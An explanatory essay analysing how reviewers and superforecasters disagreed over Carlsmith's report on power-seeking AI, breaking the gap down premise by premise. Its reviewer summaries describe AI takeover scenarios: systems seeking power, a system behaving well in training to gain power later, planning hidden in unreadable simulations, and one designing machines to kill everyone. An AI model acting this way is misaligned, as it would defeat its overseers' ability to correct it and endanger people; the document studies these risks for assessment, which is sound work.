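# What Disagreement Among Commissioned Reviewers Reveals About a Risk Argument

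## What is a commissioned review of a risk report, and what can its reviewers disagree about?

A commissioned review of a risk report is an assessment requested by the report's author, its funder or a legislature. The report explains how some harm might happen and how likely it is. The reviewer judges which steps of the reasoning hold and often gives their own probability estimate. Governments use such reviews for subjects like climate change and research on dangerous pathogens, and AI companies and philanthropic funders now commission them too.

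Reviewers of the same report can give very different probabilities. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argued in six steps that AI systems could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. His employer, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, recruited reviewers whose probabilities for this outcome differed by a factor of about a million. Open Philanthropy also backed a $231,000 contract for reviews by superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. What an author can learn from this spread in estimates depends on what caused it.

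### Why the risk comes down to an argument

An insurer can estimate the probability of a house fire by counting past fires, but nobody can do that for a catastrophe that has never happened. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes estimates of existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) as resting on theoretical argument and expert judgement, with no standard method for calculating them. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues for giving a number anyway, because imprecise and contested probabilities are normal in risk management. It adds that people cannot avoid choosing, since doing nothing is one of the options, and that they have nothing better to base the choice on.

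An argument can be wrong, though, and this changes what its conclusion means. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. Write X for the catastrophe, A for "the argument is sound", and read the vertical bar as "given that". Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

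Suppose the report's estimate of the probability of catastrophe is one in a billion. Suppose also that its argument has a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw then contributes one in a million, which is almost all of the overall probability and about a thousand times the published figure.

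For a report that puts the risk at 10%, the same correction is negligible, and finding a flaw could lower the estimate as easily as raise it. But the author still wants to know whether there is a flaw, and is badly placed to find it. Ord and colleagues recommend independent replication and opposed teams, one trying to demonstrate the danger and the other trying to assess it objectively. They cite the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which physicists ran for five years before two researchers noticed a significant gap in its safety argument. Authors also tend to spend time with people who share their worries. Carlsmith says this is true of his friends and colleagues, and of himself.

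### How a review differs from refereeing, surveys and audits

A journal referee helps an editor decide whether to publish, but a risk report's author can usually publish it even if the reviewers object. The closest official model is the review that US federal agencies arrange for their own scientific assessments, under rules from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* (2005) requires an agency, for its most influential assessments, to publish the "charge" (the written instructions to reviewers), the reviewers' names, their reports and the agency's response. Reviewers may be paid or unpaid. They may write separate letters or sit as a panel, and OMB prefers panels when time allows because the members learn from one another. Separate letters are much better for studying disagreement, because a panel that signs a joint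 report may have negotiated its differences away before anyone else sees them.

Opinion surveys reach more people than commissioned reviews do, but require less work from each person. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses. The respondents rated nine statements about AI on a five-point scale, before and after reading one brief passage. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that advanced AI systems with quite different goals would pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The responses are evidence of what people in the field believe, but little evidence of whether a particular long argument works, because Field didn't ask the respondents to read one.

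*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation by a qualified party, to assure others that its information is accurate, that it meets the relevant standards, or both. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. An auditor can compare a company's security controls with a written rule, but no such rule gives the probability that humanity loses control of AI, so two careful reviewers can both follow their instructions and still disagree about it. Audits and reviews overlap in practice, since a reviewer with access to a company's records may well verify some of its claims.

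### An invented argument with two reviewers

Suppose a report considers a soil microbe that firms hope to sell in place of fertiliser, and asks whether it could ruin the world's harvest by 2060. The microbe is fictional. The argument has three premises, a premise being one step of a risk argument:

1. Firms will sell the microbe worldwide.
2. If they do, it will spread far beyond the fields where farmers apply it.
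3. If firms sell it and it spreads, it will destroy at least a third of a year's world harvest.

The last two premises call for conditional probabilities. The conditional probability P(B | A) is the probability of B on the assumption that A is true, and it equals P(A and B) divided by P(A). It follows that P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). Applying this twice gives the probability that all three premises hold:

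P(1 and 2 and 3) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2)

A reviewer's product estimate is the result of multiplying their answers in this way. Here are the answers of two invented reviewers, Ines and Karl, with an alternative set for Karl in the last column.

| | Ines | Karl | Karl, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Premise 2, given 1 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Premise 3, given 1 and 2 | 5% | 20% | 0.5% |
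| Product estimate | 2% | 2% | 0.2% |

In the first two columns, the reviewers give the same total but disagree about every premise. Ines expects the microbe to sell and thinks it has an even chance of spreading, but she doubts that it could do much damage to crops. Karl thinks it probably won't get as far as spreading, but he considers serious crop damage much more likely than Ines does if it spreads. His figures are half of hers on each of the first two premises and four times hers on the third, so the differences cancel, and an author who looked only at the totals would think the reviewers agreed.

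In the alternative column, Karl accepts Ines's view of sales and spread but thinks crops are ten times less vulnerable than she does. His total is now a tenth of hers, and the whole gap comes from premise 3. An author who received these two reviews would do better to read about crop disease than to revise the market forecasts.

All of this assumes that the reviewers treat each premise as conditional on the earlier ones, which is harder than it sounds. Suppose Karl, in the middle column, forgets at premise 3 to assume that the microbe has spread. If the microbe can't do such damage without spreading, he would answer 5% (his 25% for spread times his 20% for damage). His product would drop from 2% to 0.5% because he counted his doubt about spread twice. Carlsmith lists this failure to update on earlier premises among the hazards of the method. Another hazard is that people hesitate to give any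 premise a very high probability, so each extra premise tends to lower the product.

As a partial check, the author can also ask the reviewer for a direct estimate, an overall probability stated without multiplying. If multiplying gives Karl 2% but his direct estimate is 4%, he may have in mind routes to disaster that the premises leave out, such as an escape from a trial plot before any firm sells the product, or he may be inconsistent. The author can't tell which from the two numbers alone, but can ask Karl why they differ.

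Log-odds are a better scale than percentage points for comparing estimates of very different sizes. 1% and 0.1% are less than one percentage point apart, though one risk is ten times the other. If an event has probability p, its odds are p/(1−p), and its log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. In base ten, 50% has log-odds of 0, 9% about −1, 1% about −2 and 0.1% about −3, so the step from 1% to 0.1% is about as large as the step from 50% to 9%.

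This scale suits overall estimates, but it can mislead about which premise accounts for a disagreement. Reviewers who give a premise 90% and 99% are about one unit apart in log-odds, as are reviewers who give it 1% and 0.1%, but the first difference changes the product by only a tenth, while the second changes it tenfold. Plain logarithms of the probabilities are the right tool for tracing a gap between product estimates back to the premises, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors.

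### What the reviewers can disagree about

Ines and Karl may not mean the same thing by "spread far beyond the fields". If she means the next farm and he means the next continent, their 50% and 25% are estimates of different things and could both be reasonable. *Why do experts disagree?* (Deroover, Knight and colleagues, 2022) presents a taxonomy of ten causes of expert disagreement, based on earlier literature and a small number of interviews. Two of the ten are ambiguities of this sort, one about the supposed cause and the other about the outcome. The paper's example is whether studies of alcohol in general count as evidence about wine.

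As that example shows, a disagreement over words can quickly become one over evidence. Ines may regard trials with a related wild microbe as relevant, and Karl may not. They could also accept the same trials and disagree only about the probability, because no rule converts three reassuring greenhouse experiments into a probability for the whole world. The distinction matters to the author, who can supply a missing study but can do much less about a difference in judgement.

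A reviewer may also reject the structure of the argument. Karl might object that the premises describe only one of several paths to disaster, so multiplying their probabilities understates the total risk. Ord and colleagues distinguish faults in an argument's background theory, in the model based on that theory, and in the calculations. A reviewer who thinks the soil ecology is mistaken is faulting the theory, and that objection is hard to express well by filling in three percentages. Such objections tend to appear in the written comments, so an author who reads only the numbers will miss them.

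Reviewers can also disagree about values, though these should matter least. OMB wants the charge to tell reviewers not to advise on policy, including how much precaution to build into an analysis. That is sensible for a question like whether to ban the microbe, but harder to follow when a premise contains a word such as "catastrophe", because a reviewer must decide how bad something has to be to count as a catastrophe before saying how likely one is.

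### Where the spread might come from

Knowing what reviewers disagree about does not explain why they disagree. Linnebo and Dellsén, in *Scientific Uncertainty and Disagreement*, suggest that decision-makers should find the source of a disagreement and respond accordingly. They regard disagreement as healthy when it comes from mutual scrutiny or a variety of methods, and as a reason for distrust when it comes from group polarisation or outside interests. Disagreement among commissioned reviewers has five possible sources, and each should leave different evidence.

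The reviewers may disagree because they have different information, in which case their disagreement should narrow once they share it. Field found that the experts least concerned about AI were also the least familiar with the safety literature. This fits that explanation, but it fits equally well with the idea that people who are already worried read the literature.

The reviewers may instead have different priors, which are the probabilities they held before reading the report. Say Ines starts at 1% and Karl at 0.01%, and both judge that the report should multiply the odds by ten. Ines ends at about 9% and Karl at about 0.1%. On a base-10 log-odds scale, multiplying the odds by ten adds one unit whatever the prior, so they remain two units apart. Sharing the evidence would not bring them closer, because they already agree about the strength of the report.

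If reviewers disagree because they interpret the premises differently, their estimates should differ most on the vaguest premises and less when the author defines the terms. Carlsmith concedes that people who disagree about one of his premises may not have the same thing in mind, and he thinks the overall probability of disempowerment is less ambiguous.

Random error would make one person's estimate vary from one occasion to the next. Carlsmith reports that his central estimate moves between about 1% and 10% with his mood and the considerations on his mind, so a tenfold gap between two reviewers might mean very little. Wright, Bolger and Rowe conclude in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* that invalid probability judgements are common where experts lack background data or feedback on outcomes, and experts have neither for an unprecedented catastrophe. But some of that error will be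 bias that a whole group shares, and averaging removes only the random part.

Finally, the spread may partly reflect how the reviewers were chosen. OMB advises agencies to select reviewers with diverse scientific perspectives, because competing views can sharpen a review. A commissioner who follows this advice deliberately adds to the spread, whereas asking only close colleagues reduces it.

An author with several reviews therefore has three questions to answer. Is the reviewers' disagreement informative about the risk, or mostly about the reviewers? Which premises cause most of it? How far should the author's own estimate move, given that different pooling rules (formulas that combine several people's probabilities into one) can give very different results from the same reviews?

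## How far apart were the reviewers of Carlsmith's AI risk report, and on which premises?

Twelve people published reviews of Carlsmith's report, and their highest overall probability is about 3.5 million times the lowest. Because he split his argument into six premises and most reviewers gave a probability for each, we can calculate how much each premise contributes to the gap.

### The argument and its six premises

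Carlsmith starts from the worry that intelligence is a very powerful force, and that people who create agents much more intelligent than themselves are "playing with fire". He then focuses on what he calls APS systems, which have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It is an agentic planner if it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. It has strategic awareness if that model is reasonably accurate about the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. A chess program plans, but it isn't an APS system because it has no model of the people who could switch it off.

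A system is misaligned if problems with its objectives lead it to behave in ways people did not intend. Carlsmith is concerned with one kind of unintended behaviour, gaining or keeping power. His premises all refer to the period up to 2070, and each assumes that the earlier ones hold.

| Premise | Claim | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% |
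| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but look attractive enough to deploy | 40% |
| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
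| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. Carlsmith would add a little for routes to disaster that don't fit the premises. His low-end estimate is about 0.1% and his high-end estimate is about 40%. The totals of eight of his twelve reviewers fall within that range.

Two of the premises are easy to misread. The "incentives" premise includes incentives to build something that has an unwanted property. For example, if people can only make flammable tables, demand for tables is an incentive to make flammable ones. The "alignment difficulty" premise compares safe systems with unsafe ones, so it can be true because safe systems are very hard to build, or because unsafe ones are easy to build and tempting to use.

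### The twelve reviews

In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Open Philanthropy asked reviewers for objections to each premise of the argument and for a rough probability, which it described as a "loose sense" of the reviewer's attitude to an imprecise claim. Carlsmith then wrote replies in many of the reviews.

Levinstein, Tarsney, Thorstad and Wallace are philosophers. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast AI progress, Garfinkel studies AI governance, and Nanda and Soares work on making AI systems safe. Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. The two anonymous reviewers are a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist.

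The reviewers could see Carlsmith's own numbers, which probably moved some of their estimates closer to his. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, described himself as less familiar with the AI debate and adopted Carlsmith's figures for three of the six premises. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, used a shorter version of the argument that merges the last three premises and drops the one about incentives.

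The last two columns of the table set each reviewer's product estimate beside the total that the reviewer gave.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product estimate | Total given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% for the last three together | – | – | 77% | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
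| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 1.7% without the last | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
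| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99% | 50% | – | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | – | under 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

The millionfold spread depends on the last two rows, Thorstad and Anonymous 2. Without them, the highest total is about 190 times the lowest. That is still a very large disagreement, since a risk at the high end would outweigh every other policy question, while some people might accept one at the low end in exchange for the benefits of AI.

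Wallace and Anonymous 1 agree only on the total, which both put at 2%. Wallace thinks APS systems probably won't be feasible by 2070, but that if people deploy dangerous ones, serious damage is nearly certain. Anonymous 1 is almost sure the systems will be feasible by then and expects warnings and corrections to prevent serious damage. New evidence that APS systems were close would raise Wallace's total a lot but barely change Anonymous 1's.

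Kokotajlo's total is well above his product estimate, partly because he distrusts the practice of multiplying many premises.

### How much of the spread each premise causes

Take Kokotajlo and Garfinkel. Kokotajlo's product estimate is about 107 times Garfinkel's, and that ratio is the product of six smaller ones:

2.6 (timelines) × 1.1 (incentives) × 5 (alignment difficulty) × 1.8 (high-impact failures) × 3.2 (disempowerment) × 1.3 (catastrophe) ≈ 107

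Taking logarithms turns this into a sum. In base ten, the whole gap is 2.03 and alignment difficulty supplies 0.70 of it, or 34%.

For more than two reviewers, the same idea needs a covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Write xᵢ for the logarithm of a reviewer's probability for premise i, and L for the logarithm of the reviewer's product estimate, so that L is the sum of the six xᵢ. The divergence share of premise i is

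sᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, L) / Var(L)

The six shares add up to 100% because the covariances of the parts with the total add up to the variance of the total. A premise gets a large share if reviewers differ widely about it and those who give it a low probability also tend to have low totals. A share can be negative if reviewers who give the premise a high probability tend to have low totals.

Eight reviewers answered all six questions with usable numbers and are not extreme outliers: Aschenbrenner, Garfinkel, Kokotajlo, Levinstein, Lifland, Nanda, Tarsney and Anonymous 1. Alignment difficulty accounts for 25% of the variation in L among them. This share is calculated from each reviewer's deviations from the average. Garfinkel's L, for example, is −2.39, which is 1.06 below the average of −1.33, and his x for alignment difficulty is −0.82, which is 0.55 below the average of −0.28. The product of these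 two deviations is 0.58. The products for all eight reviewers add up to 0.98, which is 25% of 3.97, the sum of the squared deviations of L.

The next table gives the shares for all six premises, with and without Thorstad. The last column is on the ordinary probability scale and shows what Carlsmith's 5% would become if he had given the lowest or the highest of the eight reviewers' answers on one premise and kept his own answers on the rest.

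| Premise | Share, eight reviewers | Share with Thorstad added | Carlsmith's total across the eight reviewers' range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disempowerment | 25% | 36% | 2.6% to 12.2% |
| Alignment difficulty | 25% | 48% | 1.9% to 10.3% |
| Timelines | 20% | 1% | 2.0% to 7.1% |
| High-impact failures | 17% | 6% | 0.8% to 7.1% |
| Catastrophe | 11% | 0% | 2.7% to 5.3% |
| Incentives | 2% | 9% | 3.2% to 5.8% |

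No single premise dominates the disagreement among the eight reviewers. If all six premises mattered equally, each would have a share of about 17%, and the largest shares are only 25%. Carlsmith noticed the same pattern in his disagreement with Soares, telling him that he gave more weight to the hopeful answer on many separate questions and that "this adds up".

Adding Thorstad to the other eight reviewers multiplies the variance of L by more than six, so the shares in the third column mostly describe how he differs from everyone else. He gives alignment difficulty 0.1%, while nobody else goes below 15%, and disempowerment 0.5%, while the next lowest exact figure is 20%. The share for timelines falls almost to zero because he gives that premise 75%, which is higher than most, but has the lowest total. This cancels the tendency among the other eight for reviewers with longer timelines to have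 lower totals. An author who looked only at the third column would conclude that timelines didn't matter, although three reviewers gave them as a main reason for their optimism.

Thorstad, the most confident optimist, has this effect because logarithms measure ratios. Going from 15% down to 0.1% is a factor of 150, while going from 15% up to 95% is a factor of only about 6. On the ordinary scale he hardly matters. His total is less than half a percentage point below Garfinkel's, and including him slightly reduces the variance of the product estimates. Kokotajlo and Lifland, the most worried reviewers, stand out on that scale and account for 72% of the squared deviations among the eight. Both scales are valid, but they suit different questions. A funder who wants to know whether the risk is nearer 5% or 30% should care most about the ordinary scale, while someone asking whether the risk is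 small enough to ignore needs the log scale.

Disempowerment and alignment difficulty lead on both scales, but the order of the top three premises depends on which reviewers are included. Without Garfinkel, the share for alignment difficulty falls from 25% to 12%. If Wallace is added to the eight, with his missing last answer set at 100%, timelines rank first, with 27%. With so few reviewers, a difference of five or ten points between two shares means little, and leaving out each reviewer in turn is a useful check on which results hold.

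Adding up the shares of neighbouring premises is safer, especially where reviewers found them hard to separate. Garfinkel told Open Philanthropy that he would rather estimate disempowerment directly and skip the premise about a trillion dollars of damage. The last three premises together concern whether people would recover once dangerous systems were in use. Their combined share is 53% for the eight reviewers and 43% when Thorstad is included.

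### Are safe systems much harder to build?

Answers on alignment difficulty run from Thorstad's 0.1% to Soares's 95%, with Garfinkel at 15%, Wallace at 30%, and Kokotajlo and Lifland at 75%.

Much of the dispute concerns instrumental convergence, here the idea that very different systems would share power as a sub-goal. Carlsmith uses a strong form of it, in which an APS system that misbehaves at all because of its objectives will probably also seek power in some situations. Garfinkel accepts that most of the goals one could write down would favour taking power, but he doubts that this is much evidence about the systems people will actually train.

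His counterexample is a robot that learns from human feedback not to hurt anyone and not to use doors marked "FIRE EXIT". The training building has only one such door, so the robot learns to avoid only that door. In a new building it walks through fire exits but still never hurts anyone, so it is misaligned without seeking power. Carlsmith found the example useful and conceded that his account needed more clarity here. He thought the case for instrumental convergence fits goals about outcomes better than it fits rules about conduct, and his report had covered both.

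Garfinkel also imagines a toy car that can switch its engine on or leave it off. Nearly every goal about where the car should go requires the engine, so switching it on is a strongly convergent action. Yet a trainer who always penalises switching the engine on will soon have a car that stays put, and giving the car a thousand more speeds would not make the training harder. The proportion of possible goals that favour power therefore doesn't measure how hard it is to train a system not to take power.

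Real systems are more complicated, and Garfinkel considers two ways this could matter. Training might fail to cover every kind of bad behaviour, or trainers might reward bad behaviour by mistake, as when human judges rewarded a robot that only appeared to grasp an object. He finds neither convincing as a route to world conquest, because a system would first have to pass through many stages of clumsy, visible aggression, and people would have to keep rewarding it.

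Carlsmith answers that he has in mind a different failure, in which a system behaves well in training because it has worked out that doing so will give it more power later. The trainers would then reward the bad motive along with the good behaviour, without noticing anything wrong. He grants that this is "a pretty specific kind of story" and that he would worry much less if he knew it would never happen.

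Garfinkel thinks the open question is whether killing everyone is a natural way for a useful AI system to fail, as crashing is for a plane, or an unnatural one, as exploding is for a pair of trousers. Carlsmith replied that if instrumental convergence is false, "things are really looking up", so the two agree about what would change the estimate.

Thorstad's review asked for a more positive argument for instrumental convergence. His later paper *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to mathematical results that supposedly establish it, including a model that Soares helped to write in 2015. His *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the case for existential risk needs a strong version of the thesis and that none of the leading defences establishes one. If he is right, 40% looks too high. But a claim can be true even if the arguments for it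 fail, and lowering the probability to one in a thousand requires a further reason to think the claim very unlikely from the start.

Wallace suspects that nobody will know how to build APS systems without also understanding what motivates them, and he is sceptical that people will teach goals by anything as crude as training data. If he is right, developers will do much of the work of alignment in the course of making the systems capable.

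Soares barely argues about any of this. He doesn't expect alignment to be an exceptionally hard technical problem, but thinks it only has to be too hard to finish in the time between one team having a sufficiently capable system and somebody deploying one. He compares hoping that alignment will be easy to hoping that one's code will have no bugs. He also expects institutions to behave badly under pressure. He predicts that if a system is found drafting plans to kill everyone, its developers will retrain it until the plans stop appearing and then carry on.

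Carlsmith expects a much bigger reaction to a discovery like that. He also expects alignment research to improve over years of work with systems advanced enough to provide relevant evidence. And he gives some probability to AI systems simply doing what people train them to do.

Garfinkel's 15% is therefore mainly a judgement about training, while Soares's 95% is largely a judgement about time and human competence. Better evidence about how trained systems generalise might change Garfinkel's estimate a lot and Soares's only a little. A revised report could split this premise into one question about the technical problem and another about whether developers would solve it before deploying anything.

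### Could people recover from losing control?

Aschenbrenner gives the disempowerment premise a 20% probability, half of Carlsmith's figure, and calls correction one of his two main disagreements with the report. He thinks of society as a collection of badly behaved agents that restrain one another by competing. His example is China, which has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military but has not taken over the world. A misaligned AI would likewise face rivals, including many other AI systems that people could use for cyber defence or alignment research. Governments could also intercept chip shipments or bomb data centres.

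Aschenbrenner sees two ways round these obstacles. One is "foom", a sudden jump in ability that leaves everyone else behind. The other is years of simultaneous deception by many systems while people hand them control of opposing armies. He considers the second implausible because so many systems would have to fail in the same way from the start.

Carlsmith replied that his argument does not depend on a single AI taking over. No one human has taken over the world, and human groups constantly compete with each other, but chimpanzees still have almost no say in what happens to them. Competition among misaligned AIs would protect people only if people could keep up, either by building aligned systems of equal ability, which would solve the problem, or by relying on other advantages such as cyber defence and control of computing power. He thinks these other advantages would at best buy time.

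He also disputes that failures would be independent. If nobody has worked out how to align APS systems, everybody who builds one will build a misaligned one, whether or not the systems coordinate. Training also uses far more computing power than running a finished system, so a system could be dangerous with only a small part of the world's supply.

Kokotajlo puts the probability of disempowerment at 95%. He thinks much of the optimism depends on "warning shots", failures bad enough to alarm people but small enough to survive, and he sees many ways these might never happen. Lifland puts the probability at 80% and stresses the number of actors. Safety requires that nobody deploy a dangerous system, and he thinks people forget this when they ask whether a particular system will disempower humanity. Carlsmith agreed that this condition is necessary and that the report could say so more clearly.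 He rejected Lifland's proposal to directly estimate the chance of reaching a good future, because that would bring in many unrelated risks.

Soares believes that thinking is the main bottleneck to overwhelming power. His example is a system that designs microscopic machines, hires people over the internet to make the first components, and kills everyone at once. He argues that 90% of such a design would not produce 90% of the effect, so there may be little warning. Carlsmith objected that technologies usually improve gradually. The first powered planes flew only hundreds of feet, and it took years before one could cross the Atlantic. The reply on Soares's behalf was that a nearly finished design would allow many impressive things, but would not let anyone nearly save the world.

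Carlsmith's view falls between the two camps. His *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* compares a trillion dollars of damage to about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is very far from the end of human control, and this is partly why he goes no higher than 40%. But he shares some of Kokotajlo's doubt about warning shots. He told Aschenbrenner that there may be few systems capable enough to frighten the world into a moratorium but too weak to succeed.

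Much of this depends on how far ahead misaligned systems would be of people using the best AI tools they can control. Aschenbrenner's examples all involve agents made up of humans, and they are good evidence only if the lead is modest. Soares assumes a very large one. Carlsmith later emphasised this himself in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, writing that classic analyses of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AIs could take over very easily and in many ways. Without that assumption, an AI deciding whether to seek power faces a much more complicated choice. The size of the lead would also affect the answer on alignment difficulty, so reviewers who disagree about this one fact may appear to disagree about two premises.

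### When will such systems be feasible?

Wallace gives 10% for APS systems by 2070, Aschenbrenner 25% and Garfinkel 30%. Kokotajlo gives 77% and Soares 85%.

Aschenbrenner gave his figure because he expected long-range strategic planning, which APS systems need, to be much harder than human-level language ability. He therefore expected APS systems to arrive well after other very capable AIs. He thought people would have better tools and more experience by then, so his long timelines also made him more optimistic about the later premises. The divergence share doesn't capture this effect because it uses only the probability given for each premise. Aschenbrenner's total rose from 0.5% to about 1.3% when he used Carlsmith's timelines and kept his own answers to the other premises.

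Soares argued that AI had probably come further since 1970 than it still had to go. It had since done the specific things that sceptics used to call hurdles, such as recognising images and playing Go, and he said people at conferences had stopped boldly naming tasks that AI would not manage soon. Carlsmith found this suggestive but compared it with efforts to emulate a human brain on a computer, where fifty years of impressive neuroscience might still leave more than half the work to do. He also pointed out that researchers design their tests around what AI is close to achieving, so success on those tests can make progress look greater than it is. He had spent little time on timelines in the report and mostly relied on other people's work.

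The exchange with Kokotajlo was more precise, because both men put numbers on the intermediate steps. Kokotajlo put the probability of APS systems by 2030 at about 50%, and Carlsmith put it at about 20%. They agreed that language models would probably keep improving through at least the next few tenfold increases in computing power, but disagreed about whether the result would be an APS system or only a superb predictor of text. Kokotajlo thought the remaining gap made little difference to what anyone should do, while Carlsmith thought it might matter.

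Opinions on this premise can change quickly. According to Lawfare, Aschenbrenner released a book-length manuscript in June 2024, after working at OpenAI, arguing that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could arrive as soon as 2027. AGI isn't quite the same as an APS system, but this view is hard to reconcile with the 25% chance by 2070 that he gave in 2021. If he had answered 75% then and changed nothing else, the product of his estimates would have tripled to about 1.6%.

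### Where reviewers meant different things by the same words

Garfinkel and Carlsmith disagreed at length about planning before realizing they were using the word differently. For Garfinkel, a system plans when it uses an internal simulation to improve its policy, meaning its overall way of turning inputs into actions. He suggested testing whether the system can get better at a task without learning from new experience, for instance by taking more time to think. By that test, a simple feedforward network, in which information passes once from input to output, cannot plan if its settings are frozen. Carlsmith counts a system as planning if it chooses an action by modelling what the action would lead to, even if its policy stays the same afterwards. A frozen network could in principle do that.

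Carlsmith and Garfinkel later applied their two definitions of planning to AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. One version searches through possible continuations before each move, which both men would call planning. Another version plays straight from its trained network. Garfinkel would not ordinarily call that planning, although he allowed that a network with a very large number of layers might plan under a looser definition. To tell the definitions apart, Carlsmith proposed giving a system the same problem twice and checking whether the simulating it did the first time could improve its performance the second time. Carlsmith's definition doesn't require that improvement, but he thought Garfinkel's did.

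The difference had no visible effect on the incentives premise, where both men answered 80%. It mattered more for alignment difficulty. Garfinkel's argument that dangerous behaviour would appear during training is strongest for systems that learn by trial and error that people can observe. He accepted that planning could weaken the argument, because a system might rehearse bad strategies inside a simulation that nobody can read. Carlsmith assumed that every APS system plans in his sense, and so could think up harmful actions it had never tried or been rewarded for. Some of the gap between their estimates of 15% and 40% may exist because they were imagining different systems. Even after Carlsmith's written replies, Garfinkel thought they hadn't fully understood each other.

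Aschenbrenner had trouble with the definition of "disempowerment". He expected that if people let AIs take over, the AIs would probably be only slightly misaligned, perhaps pursuing economic growth and neglecting opera. He compared this to a disliked political party winning an election. He mostly excluded such cases when he gave disempowerment 20%, and said that including them would have lowered his probability of catastrophe below 50%. His last two answers therefore depend on the definition, and their product, 10%, is more meaningful than either. Carlsmith's product for the same two premises is 38%. Carlsmith did not accept that the remaining gap was only a matter of definition, since he expected most takeovers to happen against people's wishes and to leave systems indifferent to human values in control of the future.

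Anonymous 2 probably misread a question. This reviewer gave the catastrophe premise a probability far below 0.1%, while everyone else who answered it separately gave at least 50%. Taken literally, the answer means that if nearly all of humanity permanently lost power to misaligned AI, this would almost certainly not be an existential catastrophe. More likely, the reviewer forgot to assume the earlier premises and gave the probability of a catastrophe happening at all. Anonymous 2's other answers imply a total below 0.5%, and including this one lowers that ceiling to 0.0005%. A misunderstanding that a follow-up email could have cleared up may therefore account for a factor of at least a thousand in the published spread.

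## Did superforecasters disagree in the same places, and did splitting the argument into steps matter?

In September 2022, 21 superforecasters answered almost the same questions about Carlsmith's report as the earlier reviewers. Their overall probability was well below his, because they were much more optimistic about the last three premises. They also answered a new question about whether splitting the argument into steps had distorted their estimates.

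### The Good Judgment project

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, ran the project. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started it, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding when FTX collapsed. Good Judgment classed ten participants as AI experts and eleven as non-experts. Carlsmith later added their results to his list of the published reviews, *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

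Each forecaster first worked alone. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another and revise their answers, and other superforecasters joined in. In May 2023 it reopened the questions for a final round and took the median of everyone's latest forecasts.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters working alone, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
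|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did. If he replaced only his answers on those with theirs from May 2023, his total would double to about 10%. If he replaced only his answers on the last three, it would fall to about 0.1%. Disempowerment makes the most difference, because they put it at 5% and he put it at 40%.

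Between the two rounds, the medians rose for the first three premises and fell for the last three, while the overall median more than tripled. The newcomers may account for some of this change, so it doesn't reliably measure how discussion changed people's minds.

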